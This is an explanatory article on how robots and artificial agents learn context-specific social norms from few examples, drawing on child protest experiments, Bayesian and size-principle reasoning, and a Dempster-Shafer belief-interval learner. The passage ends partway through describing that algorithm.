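# How robots and artificial agents learn context-dependent norms from few examples

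## What it means to learn a norm from a few examples

Norm learning is how a person, a robot or a software agent finds out what a community allows, requires and forbids. People do it whenever they change jobs, schools or countries, mostly without reading any rules. Machines that work among people need to do it too, because no designer can write down in advance the customs of every building a machine might enter. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a new employee at a care home, who has to work out where to walk without disturbing residents, when anyone may change the television channel and how people line up for snacks. A care robot in the same building would have to learn the same things.

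A robot enters a library for the first time and finds six people sitting silently at the tables while a group talks at normal volume at the checkout desk. The robot needs to ask a visitor something, so it has to work out whether it may speak. The library may forbid talking, in which case the group is breaking the rule. The rule may apply at the tables but not at the desk. Or there may be no rule, and the six people just have nothing to say. The robot's observations fit all three explanations, and watching for longer may only produce more observations that do.

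### Norms, and things that look like norms

Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, define a norm as an instruction to perform, or not to perform, an action in a given context. For the instruction to count as a norm, enough members of the community must follow it (prevalence), and enough of them must demand that others in the community follow it (normative demand).

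The demand condition separates norms from preferences and habits. Many people put milk in their coffee, but nobody insists that others do, so Malle and colleagues class this as a widespread preference. Getting in line to order the coffee is a norm, because people expect it of each other. Regulars who always take the same chairs have a habit, which becomes a norm if they start to object when a stranger sits in one. Values such as fairness or dignity cover a large class of actions across many settings, while a norm picks out one action in one context. In a library, keeping quiet at the tables is a norm that serves the value of consideration for other readers.

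This definition deliberately leaves out sanctions, the visible signs of disapproval or penalties that follow a violation. A norm is still a norm even if a community follows it so faithfully that nobody has ever had to enforce it. A machine that learns norms only by watching for sanctions will therefore miss the ones that everyone follows.

Every norm has a deontic operator, a label that marks an action as obligatory, permitted or forbidden. Malle and colleagues write a norm as a relation 𝔻(A, C), where 𝔻 is the operator, A the action and C the context. The norms of the library, for example, might include *forbidden(talk, tables)* and *permitted(talk, desk)*. Norms also vary in strength. English speakers distinguish between frowning upon an action and forbidding it, and between suggesting an action and requiring it. Malle and colleagues therefore let the operator take any value from 0 (forbidden)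 through 0.5 (permitted) to 1 (obligatory). They also mention a proposal to show how uncertain that value is by putting an interval around it, and one family of learning systems builds on this idea.

Context means the setting, roles and circumstances in which a norm applies, including the room, the time of day, the kind of event, who is present and what part the agent plays. Roles are easy to overlook. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* describes norms as marking out what is appropriate for various members of a group in different situations. Malle and colleagues point out that a machine with no notion of roles would watch a classroom and conclude that the teacher keeps breaking the rules. If the people talking at the checkout desk are librarians, the robot may learn little from them about what visitors may do.

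When Malle and colleagues asked people to name the prescriptions that held in various everyday scenes, such as a board room or a jogging path, 95% of the answers applied to only one scene. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) reports judgments from 25,422 people in 90 societies on 15 behaviors in 10 situations, including the library, and finds that norms vary far more between situations than between societies. A robot is therefore likely to make a worse mistake by applying a park rule in a library than by applying one country's library rule in another country.

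### What people do and what they approve of

The two conditions in the definition correspond to an older distinction in social psychology between descriptive norms, which are what people in a context usually do, and injunctive norms, which are what they think one ought to do. These mostly coincide, so a learner can confuse them for a long time without detecting the error.

Littering is the classic case in which what people usually do differs from what they approve of. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, left handbills under the windshield wipers of cars in a hospital garage and watched what 139 returning visitors did with them. The garage floor was clean for some visitors, while for others the experimenters had strewn it with wrappers, cups and handbills. In the clean garage 11% dropped the handbill, against 41% in the littered one. The litter changed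 what seemed usual without changing the strong and widespread social disapproval of littering. When an accomplice first dropped a handbill in plain view, which drew attention to the floor, the gap widened to 6% against 54%. FORRT's teaching text *Social Norms* summarizes a later replication by Bergquist and colleagues, which again found that the state of the surroundings influenced littering, though in that study even a single piece of litter could lead people to drop their own.

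A robot that learned norms by counting how often people do things would conclude from the dirty garage that handbills belong on the floor. Still, frequency is a reasonable first guess at what people approve of. In the survey of 90 societies, how common people believed an act to be and how appropriate they rated it correlated at 0.84 across the 150 pairings of behavior and situation. That leaves room for a fair number of acts that are common but disapproved of, or rare but acceptable.

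### The evidence a newcomer can get

Other people's behavior is the easiest evidence to get and usually the most plentiful. It shows how common an action is, but not directly whether a norm requires it. In an example from Malle and colleagues, many people at the beach on a hot day eat ice cream and many stand in line for it, but only standing in line follows a norm. Two clues help to tell the difference. People obeying a norm tend to act alike, as they do in a queue, and they often act against their immediate interests, since everyone in the queue would rather be served at once. Even so, behavior reveals almost nothing about prohibitions, because someone who complies with a prohibition does nothing that an onlooker could see. If nobody in a library is playing the trumpet or knitting, a robot can't learn by watching which of the two the librarian would object to. Children nevertheless infer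 norms from what others do from the age of two or three.

A sanction is direct evidence of demand. If the librarian hushes somebody, the robot learns that at least one person with the standing to object does object to something. But somebody has to break the rule first, and Malle and colleagues note that people voice disapproval less often in societies where compliance is high, which is where one would most like a machine to learn. The absence of a sanction is weak evidence that an act is allowed. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026), a comparison of language models with human raters, found that people prefer restraint when they respond to violations, so many forbidden acts will pass without comment. Praise helps even less, because people rarely thank a visitor for being quiet. Obligations are therefore harder to learn from approval than prohibitions are from disapproval.

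An explicit instruction, written or spoken, can give the operator and the action in a single example, but it tends to leave out the context. A "No talking" sign does not make clear whether the rule applies at the checkout desk, or whether whispering counts. Signs and spoken rules are also rarer than one might expect, given how many norms there are.

Asking lets the learner choose the case it is least sure about, including acts it has never seen anyone perform. But one person's answer is a noisy measure of what the community thinks. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, used ratings from 555 Americans of how appropriate various behaviors are in various situations, on a scale from 0 to 9. Each pairing of behavior and situation received about 40 ratings, and the typical standard error of the average was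 0.32, which implies a standard deviation of about two points between individual raters (0.32 × √40). A robot that asks one visitor may easily get an answer two points from the consensus.

Last, the learner can act and let others correct it. This evidence concerns the robot itself, so the robot doesn't have to infer whether a rule for visitors also applies to machines. But the correction comes only after the robot has broken the norm, and Malle and colleagues argue against letting machines learn what is acceptable by trial and error among people. People also seldom explain their corrections. The librarian may have objected to the talking, the volume, or the robot's blocking the aisle. Li and colleagues nonetheless found that current language models improved their beliefs about a hidden norm chiefly after their own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after watching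 others comply.

### Few examples, and what came before them

Few-shot learning means learning something new from a handful of examples. *Generalizing from a Few Examples*, a survey by Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), uses "one-shot" for learning from a single labeled example and "zero-shot" for learning from none. The survey explains that few-shot learning is hard because a rule that fits a few examples may not be a good rule. With thousands of examples, the rule that best fits the data is probably close to the best rule available, but with five, many rules fit equally well, and the one the learner picks may do badly on the sixth. The learner therefore has to choose among them using prior knowledge, meaning whatever information it has before the examples arrive. Prior knowledge can supply extra data from related tasks, reduce the hypothesis space (the set of candidate rules the learner can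 consider), or guide the search through that space.

Sample efficiency measures how few examples a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. The number means little unless we also know what was built into the learner. For example, two robots might both behave properly in the library after one observation. An engineer gave the first robot the rule "quiet at the tables, talk at the desk" and a detector for desks, while the second started with only the idea that places have rules. Their scores are equal, but the engineer supplied most of what the first robot knows. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that a developer can raise performance on a known task by building in knowledge or by adding training data, so a test of learning ability has to control for both.

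Large language models, programs trained on enormous quantities of text, can use prior knowledge to predict norms without being given examples. Strimling and colleagues asked GPT-4.5 to predict the average American rating for 555 pairings of a behavior and a setting, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church, and gave it no examples. Its predictions accounted for 89% of the variation in the averages and came closer to them than the ratings of any of the 555 participants. This comparison somewhat favors the model, because it had to predict the average while the participants gave their own judgments. Wang and colleagues' terminology would class this as zero-shot performance, but it would be odd to call it learning from little data, given how much text the model was trained on.

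Models have less prior knowledge to draw on where a community's norms differ from those they have absorbed. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, tested four newer models against the survey of 90 societies. On average, the models estimated the differences between societies at less than half their measured size. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter. For a typical pairing, their estimates correlated with the survey at only 0.23 to 0.33. For this reason, some experimenters use arbitrary norms, which are rules with no evident purpose that a learner cannot have met before. Li and colleagues built their whole test from 50 such norms.

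Robots can legitimately use prior knowledge to learn norms, as people do. Malle and colleagues recommend that designers give a robot an initial set of known norms and let it revise and extend them from experience. An account of how the robot learned a norm should include this initial set as well as the examples.

### Bayes' rule in the library

Bayes' rule states exactly how a starting belief and new evidence combine. A learner gives each hypothesis H a prior, its degree of belief before seeing the evidence E. It multiplies the prior by the probability that E would occur if H were true, then divides by the total over all hypotheses so that the results add up to 1. The result is the posterior, the degree of belief after the evidence:

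P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / Σ P(E | H′) × P(H′), summing over every hypothesis H′.

The three accounts of the library are the hypotheses, each with a prior of one third. The following numbers are made up but plausible. Where a rule forbids talking, a person or group talks 5% of the time anyway. At a table with no rule, people talk 30% of the time, because most are reading. At a desk with no rule, they talk 50% of the time. Each of the six readers, and the group at the desk, counts as one independent observation.

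| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of what the robot saw | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking forbidden everywhere | 1/3 | 0.95⁶ × 0.05 = 0.037 | 8% |
| Forbidden at tables, permitted at desk | 1/3 | 0.95⁶ × 0.50 = 0.368 | 79% |
| Permitted everywhere | 1/3 | 0.70⁶ × 0.50 = 0.059 | 13% |

The robot can be 92% confident (79 plus 13) that it may speak at the desk, but only 13% confident that it may speak at the tables. The observation of the talking group accounts for nearly all the difference in probability between the first two hypotheses. The six silent readers are equally likely under both, so after the readers alone, each hypothesis has a probability of 46%.

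Suppose the librarian now hushes the group, and that this happens 30% of the time when talking there breaks a rule and 1% of the time when it does not. The probability that the library forbids talking everywhere then rises from 8% to 72%. If the librarian lets the group talk on, it falls only to 6%. A sanction is much stronger evidence than its absence because people seldom object, even when a rule is broken.

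The robot's starting beliefs matter as much. A robot that starts with 60% on a total ban, 10% on the split rule and 30% on no rule ends up with only 48% on the split rule after the same seven observations. A robot that can represent only "forbidden everywhere" and "permitted everywhere", and starts with even odds, does worse. It reaches 62% for "permitted everywhere" and may well start a conversation among the readers. More evidence of the same kind will not help, because the rule it needs is missing from its hypothesis space. A larger space has a drawback too, since it contains more candidates to rule out.

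A report that a machine has learned a norm from five examples, or from one, leaves out most of what readers need to judge the claim. They also need to know how many examples the machine needed in total, counting questions and corrections as well as observations. They need to know what its designers or earlier training gave it in advance, including the list of rules it could consider. Finally, they need to know whether it keeps contexts apart, so that it doesn't apply what it learns at the checkout desk elsewhere.

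## What young children infer from a single action

*Rational learners and parochial norms* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2023) cites an analysis of conversations between parents and young children, in which parents seldom taught moral rules explicitly and mostly said "no!" or "don't!" when they did. Yet by the age of three, many children who have seen an adult handle an unfamiliar object once will protest when somebody else handles it differently. Three-year-olds are therefore a natural standard for a machine that has to learn norms from a few examples.

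### Protest as a measure

A child who copies an adult may think that this is the right way to act, or may just be copying. Interviews can distinguish the two, but not with two-year-olds. Researchers can time how long infants look at a surprising event, and infants around their first birthday do seem to expect different people to use an object in the same way. But Schmidt and Rakoczy (2023) point out in *Children's Acquisition and Application of Norms* that a long look can't show whether an infant thinks an act is wrong, which would involve an injunctive norm, or only unusual, which would involve a descriptive one.

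By Malle and colleagues' definition, a norm differs from a habit in that people demand that others follow it. To see whether children make this demand, researchers watch whether a child objects when someone else breaks a rule and the child loses nothing by it.

Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, ran an early experiment of this kind with 24 two-year-olds and 24 three-year-olds from German daycare centers. In one task, an adult showed the child two ways to get a building block into the gutter at the end of a foam board: pushing it with a wooden bat, or tilting the board so that the block slid. In the experimental condition, the adult called the pushing "daxing" and treated the tilting as a slip. In the control condition, the adult presented both as equally good and named neither. After the child had taken a turn, a puppet called Max tilted the board. This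 was a mistake in the experimental condition, where Max had just announced that he was going to dax, but not in the control condition, where he had said only that he was going to show the child something.

The researchers coded two kinds of protest from the videotapes. Normative protest used language about right and wrong ways to act, as in "No! It does not go like this!" Imperative protest told Max what to do, as in "Take the stick!" Such orders are indirect evidence that children see a norm if they are more frequent when Max has made a mistake than in the control condition, because children who merely liked the bat should give as many orders in both.

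Three-year-olds showed more normative protest when the tilting was a mistake than when it was not, but two-year-olds did not. When the researchers also counted imperative protest, children objected more to the mistake, with no reliable difference between the ages.

The control children in this experiment never learned a rule, so their behavior could not show whether children apply a rule only in the right context. Rakoczy and colleagues therefore taught another 24 three-year-olds to "dax", a game played with building blocks, and the children learned the same rules in both conditions. Max then started to build with the blocks in the ordinary way. Before some tasks he said that he wanted to dax too, and before others that he did not want to dax and would rather build. The three-year-olds protested far more when he had said he was joining the game. The effect size (partial eta squared, which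 ranges from 0 to 1) was 0.70 with both kinds of protest counted. In a simplified game, 24 two-year-olds showed the same pattern with an effect size of 0.23, but they made too few normative protests for the researchers to analyze.

One sentence from Max was thus enough to move an act out of the context where the rule applied. *Young children's understanding of the context-relativity of normative rules in conventional games* (Rakoczy, Brosche and colleagues, 2009) used actual places as the contexts. Familiar objects kept their ordinary use at one location and had a special function in a game at another, so the ordinary use was a mistake only at the second. Schmidt and Rakoczy conclude from this work that by age three, children object to an act only in the context where it is a mistake. A three-year-old's hypothesis space therefore includes both kinds of library rule in the earlier calculation,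 a total ban and a ban at the tables.

Protest is more informative than silence. In the 2008 experiments, children who spoke up during a warm-up, when Max made practical blunders such as forgetting a tool, also protested more in the games (a correlation of 0.46). Some of the silent children had probably noticed the mistake but were shy. *Young children's protest*, a critique of the method, argues that children's objections have more than one possible explanation. The control conditions rule out a simple dislike of tilting or building, but they are weaker evidence of what two-year-olds have in mind, since a child who orders Max to take the stick may only want the game to go on as before.

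### Norms inferred without teaching

The children who learned to dax heard a name for the game, had an adult explain it or point out an error, and took one or more turns themselves. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011) removed most of this help in *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*. An adult performed an odd action, such as pushing a block across a board with a suction cup, without naming it or suggesting that there was a right way to do it. The child had one turn with the objects, and then Max did something else with them.

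The 64 three-year-olds each saw the action in one of four versions, with 16 children per version. In two versions, the adult took the objects out of his own box and handled them as if they were familiar. In the other two, he came across an unknown box, muttered "Huh, what's that?" and shrugged as he performed exactly the same action. The versions also differed in whether the adult was teaching. He either called the child by name and made eye contact, or was a stranger who worked at a separate table and never looked at anyone. Each child did four tasks, and the table shows how many children protested in at least one.

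| | Adult seems to know the objects | Adult seems to make the action up |
|---|---|---|
| Adult demonstrates for the child | 15 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Child happens to see a stranger | 14 of 16 | 8 of 16 |

Children protested in an average of 2.47 of the four tasks when the adult seemed to know the objects, compared with 1.13 when he seemed to be improvising. Whether he was teaching made no difference. Schmidt and colleagues take this as evidence against natural pedagogy, the theory that children treat a demonstration as general knowledge because of eye contact and similar signals. However, the study counted protest fairly broadly, including ordering Max to do something, pointing at the missing object and handing it to him, as well as explicitly saying how things should go.

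Children also copied the action more often when the adult seemed to know it, so they might have objected only because Max did something different from what they had just done. To check this, Schmidt and colleagues looked only at tasks in which the child had copied the action in full. Children still protested in 70% of these tasks when the adult had been confident and in 42% when the adult had improvised. Of the 20 tasks in which a child had not copied any part of the action, only one led to a protest.

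Schmidt and Rakoczy's review describes a 2016 experiment by Schmidt, Butler, Heinz and Tomasello. Three-year-olds happened to see a stranger take junk out of a trash bag and do something pointless with it, such as pushing a damaged snail shell forward with a piece of wood. Nobody had taught the children to do this, and the junk was unlikely to have a proper use. The children still imitated the action and protested when a third party later used the junk differently. They inferred a norm unless the adult had marked the action as an accident.

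The most important cue in these studies is that the adult acted intentionally, and an appearance of familiarity strengthens the effect. Teaching is not necessary, although Butler (2015) found that it affects how strong the inference is. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2019) note that children under three don't seem to infer a norm from a single act in this way, and may need more guidance or spoken instruction.

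Three-year-olds also learn prohibitions by watching others. They treat the way they saw something done as the only right way, so they rule out all the alternatives at once, without having seen anyone avoid them or get into trouble for them. This is quick, but it works only if there really is one right way.

### The size principle

Statistical accounts of norm learning try to explain how a learner can infer rules from a few examples without a special instinct for rules. Their central idea is the size principle, under which a learner choosing among rules that fit the examples should favor the one that covers the fewest cases. This preference should grow stronger with each further example that fits that rule.

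Suppose a narrow library rule forbids four noisy acts, which are talking, singing, phoning and playing music. A wide rule forbids those four and twelve others, such as eating, running and sleeping. A newcomer hears the librarian rebuke one person for talking, another for singing and a third for phoning. If each rebuke is equally likely to be for any act the rule forbids, each of these had a probability of 1/4 under the narrow rule and 1/16 under the wide one. Each example therefore favors the narrow rule by 4 to 1, and all three together favor it by 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1. If the newcomer began with even odds, they would be 80% sure of the narrow rule after one rebuke and 98% sure after three.

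Nobody has told the newcomer that eating is allowed, but three rebukes in a row for noise suggest it is, because they would be a suspicious coincidence if the rule also covered eating and running. A single rebuke for eating would rule out the narrow rule that forbids only noise.

The calculation depends on how the examples came about. If the newcomer picks three noisy acts and asks the librarian about each, the librarian will answer "forbidden" every time under both rules, so the odds stay even. A robot that chooses its own questions therefore can't apply the size principle to the answers as it would to rebukes it happened to overhear.

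Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), use the principle to explain why people distinguish, in many moral rules, between causing an outcome and letting it happen. "Don't break the vases" forbids knocking one over, but does not obviously require anyone to catch a falling vase. Nichols and colleagues propose that people learn such distinctions from the examples, whereas other theorists trace them to emotion or to an innate moral grammar. A rule against causing an outcome covers fewer cases than a rule against causing or allowing it, so if every violation a learner hears about is a case of causing, the narrower rule becomes more probable. The blog post *Learning social rules* (2016) summarizes the experiments. Participants given examples of someone causing a bad outcome extended the rule to other actions with other outcomes, but not to cases in which someone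 had merely failed to prevent one.

The size principle can't easily explain why a single example was enough to produce this result. The narrow rule forbids only causing an outcome, while the wide rule also forbids allowing it. If allowing adds as many cases as causing, the wide rule is twice the size of the narrow one, and one example favors the narrow rule by only 2 to 1. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, consider an innate bias as a possible explanation and suggest an alternative. Most of the rules that people learn forbid actions, so people form an overhypothesis, a general belief about what rules are like, and expect the next rule to be of the same kind. On this account, participants drew on the rules they had learned throughout their lives as well as the one example in the experiment.

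Three-year-olds who object after one action must also be relying heavily on what they believed beforehand. Suppose there are ten ways to get a block into the gutter, and the child has no idea which, if any, is the right one. If any way will do, the adult has a 1 in 10 chance of choosing the suction cup. If there is one right way and the adult knows it, the chance that it is the suction cup is also 1 in 10, so seeing the adult use it gives the child no evidence that a right way exists. Only a second adult making the same choice would give such evidence, because a match is ten times as likely if there is a right way and both adults know it, though they might just share a habit. But if the child already expects there to be a right way, the first action is enough to show which one it is. An adult's confident manner can raise that expectation, and a shrug or an accident can lower it.

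### Whom a norm binds

A learner also has to work out who a norm applies to. For example, only cashiers may take money from the register. Partington and colleagues asked whether people use the size principle to work this out.

In one experiment, 480 adults saw an island with about 100 inhabitants of two invented kinds, Hibbles and Glerks. About 35% of each group wore a ribbon. A video then highlighted four ribbon-wearers, all from one group, with the comment "This is against the rule." Participants judged whether a ribbon-wearer from the other group was also breaking the rule. The group that supplied the four examples made up 20%, 50% or 80% of the island's inhabitants, depending on the participant.

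If the rule covers the whole island and the examples are drawn at random, all four are unlikely to come from a group that makes up a fifth of the population, but much more likely to come from one that makes up four fifths. The model of Partington and colleagues gives each hypothesis a likelihood of (1/size)ⁿ, where n is the number of examples and size is the share of the population that the rule covers. With a 20% group, the odds in favor of the narrow rule are (1/0.2)⁴, or 625 to 1.

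| Share of island in the sampled group | Odds for the narrow rule after four examples | Predicted belief in the wide rule, from even priors | Adults' judgments that the rule covers the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 625 to 1 | under 1% | 28% |
| 50% | 16 to 1 | 6% | 39% |
| 80% | 2.4 to 1 | 29% | 48% |

The adults' judgments shifted in the direction the size principle predicts, but they applied the rule to the other group much more often than the formula predicts. Partington and colleagues attribute the difference to an inclusive bias, a prior belief that rules tend to apply to everybody. But no single prior reproduces all three results. If the share of inclusive judgments measures how strongly people believe in the wide rule, the 20% result requires a prior of about 240 to 1 in favor of that rule, the 50% result about 10 to 1, and the 80% result about 2 to 1. People seem to respond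 to group size much more weakly than the formula predicts, perhaps because they treat four examples in one video as little more than a single piece of evidence.

The researchers repeated the experiment over video calls with 120 children aged five to eight, using only the 20% and 80% groups. Seven- and eight-year-olds behaved much like the adults. They applied the rule to everyone, including a purple visitor from elsewhere, in 12 of 51 trials when the examples came from the small group and in 25 of 45 when they came from the large one. Five- and six-year-olds applied it to everyone in most trials with either group (29 of 47 with the small one and 26 of 45 with the large one). These counts exclude about a fifth of the trials, in which the child did not apply the rule even to another member of the sampled group.

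The younger children must have some ability to reason about samples. In earlier work by Kushnir and others, three- and four-year-olds watched someone pick blue flowers out of a box of mostly red circles and inferred that the person liked blue flowers. When the children on the video calls had to put the rule into their own words, their answers also varied somewhat with the size of the group, though less at the younger ages. The younger children appear to expect so firmly that rules apply to everyone that four examples barely change that expectation.

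On a rival account, children treat whatever a group usually does as binding on its members, and assume that the norm doesn't apply outside the group. Its supporters argue on evolutionary grounds that people who readily picked up their own community's ways would have coordinated better with its members. The main evidence comes from Roberts, Gelman and Ho, who told children aged 3 to 12 that Hibbles eat one kind of berry and Glerks another. Most of the children said it was not okay for a Glerk to eat the Hibbles' berries, and the younger ones were especially likely to say so. Roberts and colleagues later reported that the tendency also appears in China, with some variation.

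The island experiments count against the strong form of this account, in which noticing two groups is enough to make a child treat them differently. Ribbons were equally common in both groups, so group habits can't explain why the answers changed with group size. The youngest children, who should show an automatic group bias most clearly, treated the groups differently least often. But the berry experiments used different evidence. "Hibbles eat red berries" describes a whole group, while "This is against the rule" refers to individuals, and children may well take a statement about a group to mean that its members are supposed to act that way.

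Partington and colleagues also object that earlier studies measured bias by comparing children's answers with chance. All the evidence in such studies fits the narrow rule, so even an unbiased Bayesian would choose it more than half the time. Their meta-analysis of 1,369 children aged 4 to 13 found that the children's answers were in line with the evidence they had received. They don't claim to have ruled out group bias outside the laboratory.

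The kind of norm probably matters as well. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2012) compared how three-year-olds react to violators from their own group and from another. Partington and colleagues read the results as showing that children hold everyone to moral norms but apply conventional ones, such as the rules of a game, mainly to their own group. A general preference for either wide rules or group rules would not predict that difference. A learner would need separate priors for different kinds of norm, and an account of learning from few examples would also have to explain where those priors come from.

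### Norms where there are none

Children who learn norms from single actions sometimes learn norms that don't exist. In the 2011 experiment, they protested in more than a quarter of the tasks even when the adult was visibly making things up. The warm-up may have contributed by accustoming them to Max getting things wrong. But Schmidt and colleagues also suggest that children may assume by default that adults' actions follow norms, and call such children "promiscuous normativists."

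Schmidt and Rakoczy think the same tendency may explain two other findings. Children who learn that most Hibbles wear red conclude that a new Hibble ought to wear red. And when children copy an adult who is opening a box or working a device, they often reproduce steps that plainly do nothing, seemingly because they take those steps to be part of the proper procedure. They object if somebody else leaves the steps out, but skip them themselves when the goal is just to get the job done.

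Children even enforce rules they invented themselves. Wolf, Iva and colleagues (2026), in *Young children enforce self-created norms promiscuously*, asked 128 five-year-olds to come up with a way to play with a toy while some puppets watched. A new puppet then played with the toy differently. The five-year-olds protested about equally often whether they had devised the game with others or had invented and played it alone. A further 64 three-year-olds showed the same pattern but protested less often. Describing the activity in the instructions as a game with rules, rather than only a way to play, made no difference. In the solo condition, no community shared the child's rule, so these children can't have inferred a norm from other people's behavior.

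Schmidt and Rakoczy suggest that the tendency to infer a norm from a single action may help children acquire a great many practices quickly. Rough numbers show how this could work. Suppose that 80 of every 100 deliberate actions a child sees follow a convention, and that each of the other 20 could be done equally well in ten ways. A child who assumes a norm every time acquires 80 real norms and 20 false ones. A child who waits until a second adult does the same thing acquires only about 2 false norms, but learns nothing from actions that come up only once. When conventions are this common, the first child does well, provided that false norms do little harm and later experience corrects them. The protest experiments measure how quickly children acquire a norm, but not how quickly they give up a false one.

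Adults don't treat everything as subject to a rule. In *Rational rules*, Nichols gives a statistical account of how people can arrive at the opposite default, a principle of liberty that permits whatever no rule forbids. It is also unclear how widespread the childhood default is. Almost all the children in the 2008 and 2011 experiments were native German speakers in urban daycare centers, and Partington and colleagues do not claim that their own findings extend to other cultures.

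How much harm a false norm does also depends on how the learner acts on it. A three-year-old who scolds a puppet over a snail shell does no harm, but a care robot would if it saw one resident take the chair by the window, made the same kind of inference, and told the other residents not to sit there.

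## Belief intervals learned from what people say is allowed

To learn whether anyone may sit in the chair by the window, a robot can ask the residents instead of inferring a rule from what one of them did. Each answer is only one person's opinion, so the robot has to combine several, and it should keep track of how many answers its conclusion is based on. *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts* (Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, 2017) proposes a learner that does both. For each norm, it keeps two numbers that start at 0 and 1 and move closer together as answers come in.

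### The survey data

The learner's data come from two experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues (2017) describe the experiments in more detail in *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems*.

In the first experiment, 100 people each looked at pictures of four everyday scenes from a set of eight that included a library, a boardroom, a beach and a jogging path. They had 60 seconds per picture to type as many actions as they could. Some listed what one is allowed to do there, others what one is not allowed to do, and others what one is supposed to do. Of the seven permitted actions named most often for each scene, 84% came up for only one scene, compared with 95% for prescribed actions.

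In the second experiment, 360 people saw the same pictures and judged 14 actions for each. Seven were actions the first group had often listed for that scene, and the other seven came from the lists for other scenes. For the library, the first seven included reading and studying, and the other seven included eating (from the beach), running (from the jogging path) and talking (from the restaurant). Participants who judged permissions accepted the library's own actions 99% of the time and those from other scenes 43% of the time. Across all eight scenes, the rates were 97.2% and 66.1%.

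A robot that asks open questions about what is allowed would get different answers from one that asks about particular actions. When people listed what is allowed in a library, only 32% mentioned using computers, but 95% said it was allowed when the experimenters asked about it directly. The learner uses the yes-or-no answers.

These answers are judgments about what is allowed, so they bear directly on injunctive norms. Sarathy and colleagues nonetheless describe the task as learning from observation. They suggest that a robot could count seeing a person be quiet in a library as that person's "yes" to a norm of being quiet. Such a robot could make the same error as one that learned about littering by counting handbills on the floor. Their tests don't evaluate this idea, because every data point is a person's answer to a question.

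### Mass, belief and plausibility

The pairs of numbers come from Dempster-Shafer theory, a way of reasoning about evidence that Dempster introduced in the 1960s and Shafer developed in a 1976 book. Unlike ordinary probability theory, it lets a learner assign belief to a group of possibilities without deciding how to split that belief among them.

The learner starts from a list of mutually exclusive possibilities, called the frame of discernment and written Θ. For a norm about talking in the library, the possibilities are that talking is permitted and that it is not. The learner then uses the evidence to assign each set of possibilities a mass between 0 and 1. The masses add up to 1, and the empty set gets none. Fagin and Halpern (2013), in *A New Approach to Updating Beliefs*, describe a set's mass as the weight of evidence for it that has not already been assigned to a smaller set inside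 it.

Suppose that what a robot has heard so far gives a mass of 0.5 to "permitted" and 0.2 to "not permitted". The remaining 0.3 goes to the two together, because that part of the evidence doesn't favor either. The belief in a claim A is the total mass of all the sets that guarantee it, and its plausibility is whatever the belief in its opposite leaves over:

Bel(A) = Σ m(B), summing over every set B contained in A

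Pl(A) = 1 − Bel(not A)

Here the belief that talking is permitted is 0.5 and the plausibility is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. These give the uncertainty interval [0.5, 0.8], whose width, 0.3, is the amount the evidence left uncommitted. The interval [0, 1] means no evidence, while [0.5, 0.5] means plenty of evidence, evenly balanced. The main advantage of using two numbers is that they distinguish these cases, whereas a single probability of 0.5 could represent either.

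Sarathy and colleagues attach such an interval to the deontic operator of a norm:

𝔻_C^[α, β] A

The operator 𝔻, context C and action A are as before, α is the belief, and β is the plausibility. In their illustration, "forbidden" has the interval [0.9, 1] for yelling in a library and [0.3, 0.6] for talking there. They use the center of the interval as the learner's estimate of whether the operator applies, and the width to indicate how much evidence the learner has.

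Fagin and Halpern distinguish between reading such an interval as bounds on an unknown probability and reading it as a summary of the evidence. *Visions of a generalized probability theory* (2018) reports their view that many of the theory's practical problems come from confusing the two. Sarathy and colleagues use both readings, stating that the interval contains the true probability and that its width represents the amount of evidence. For a norm, the obvious candidate for the true probability is the share of the community that would say yes. Sarathy and colleagues' results can be used to check whether the intervals contain that share.

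### The algorithm

The algorithm works on one norm set at a time. A norm set, which Sarathy and colleagues call a "norm frame", is a group of norms that share a context and an operator, such as six permissions for the library.

1. Take the norm set and the data. Each entry in the data holds one person's answers to every question in the set, with 1 for yes, 0 for no and a blank for no answer. It also carries a weight for how reliable that person is, which was the same for everyone in the tests.
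2. List every possible combination of yes and no as a separate possibility. Six norms give 2⁶ = 64 combinations, and 14 norms give 16,384.
3. Put all the mass on the whole list, so that m(Θ) = 1. Every norm now has the interval [0, 1].
4. Take the next person's answers, d. For each norm N, choose a weight p₁ for the old interval and a weight p₂ for the new evidence. The two must add up to 1.
5. Work out what d implies about N, using a formula for conditional belief from Fagin and Halpern:

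   Bel(N | d) = Bel(N ∩ d) / [Bel(N ∩ d) + Pl(d \ N)]

   Pl(N | d) = Pl(N ∩ d) / [Pl(N ∩ d) + Bel(d \ N)]

   Here N ∩ d contains the possibilities that fit both the answers and the norm, and d \ N those that fit the answers but not the norm.
6. Mix the old interval with the new evidence:

   new Bel(N) = p₁ × old Bel(N) + p₂ × Bel(N | d)

   new Pl(N) = p₁ × old Pl(N) + p₂ × Pl(N | d)
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 for each person, then report the final intervals.

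The mixing in step 6 comes from earlier work on sensors and data fusion. In *Conditioning and updating evidence*, Kulasekere, Premaratne and colleagues (2004) proposed combining old and conditional evidence this way so that a system could give its existing evidence a chosen amount of "inertia".

Step 5, followed literally, fails on the first answer. All the mass is still on the whole list, so the belief in any narrower set is 0. If the first person says that talking is allowed, every possibility that fits the answer also fits the norm, so Pl(d \ N) is also 0 and the formula for belief becomes 0/0. If the first person says no, the formula for plausibility becomes 0/0. Fagin and Halpern avoid this by defining the conditional only when the belief in d is above zero.

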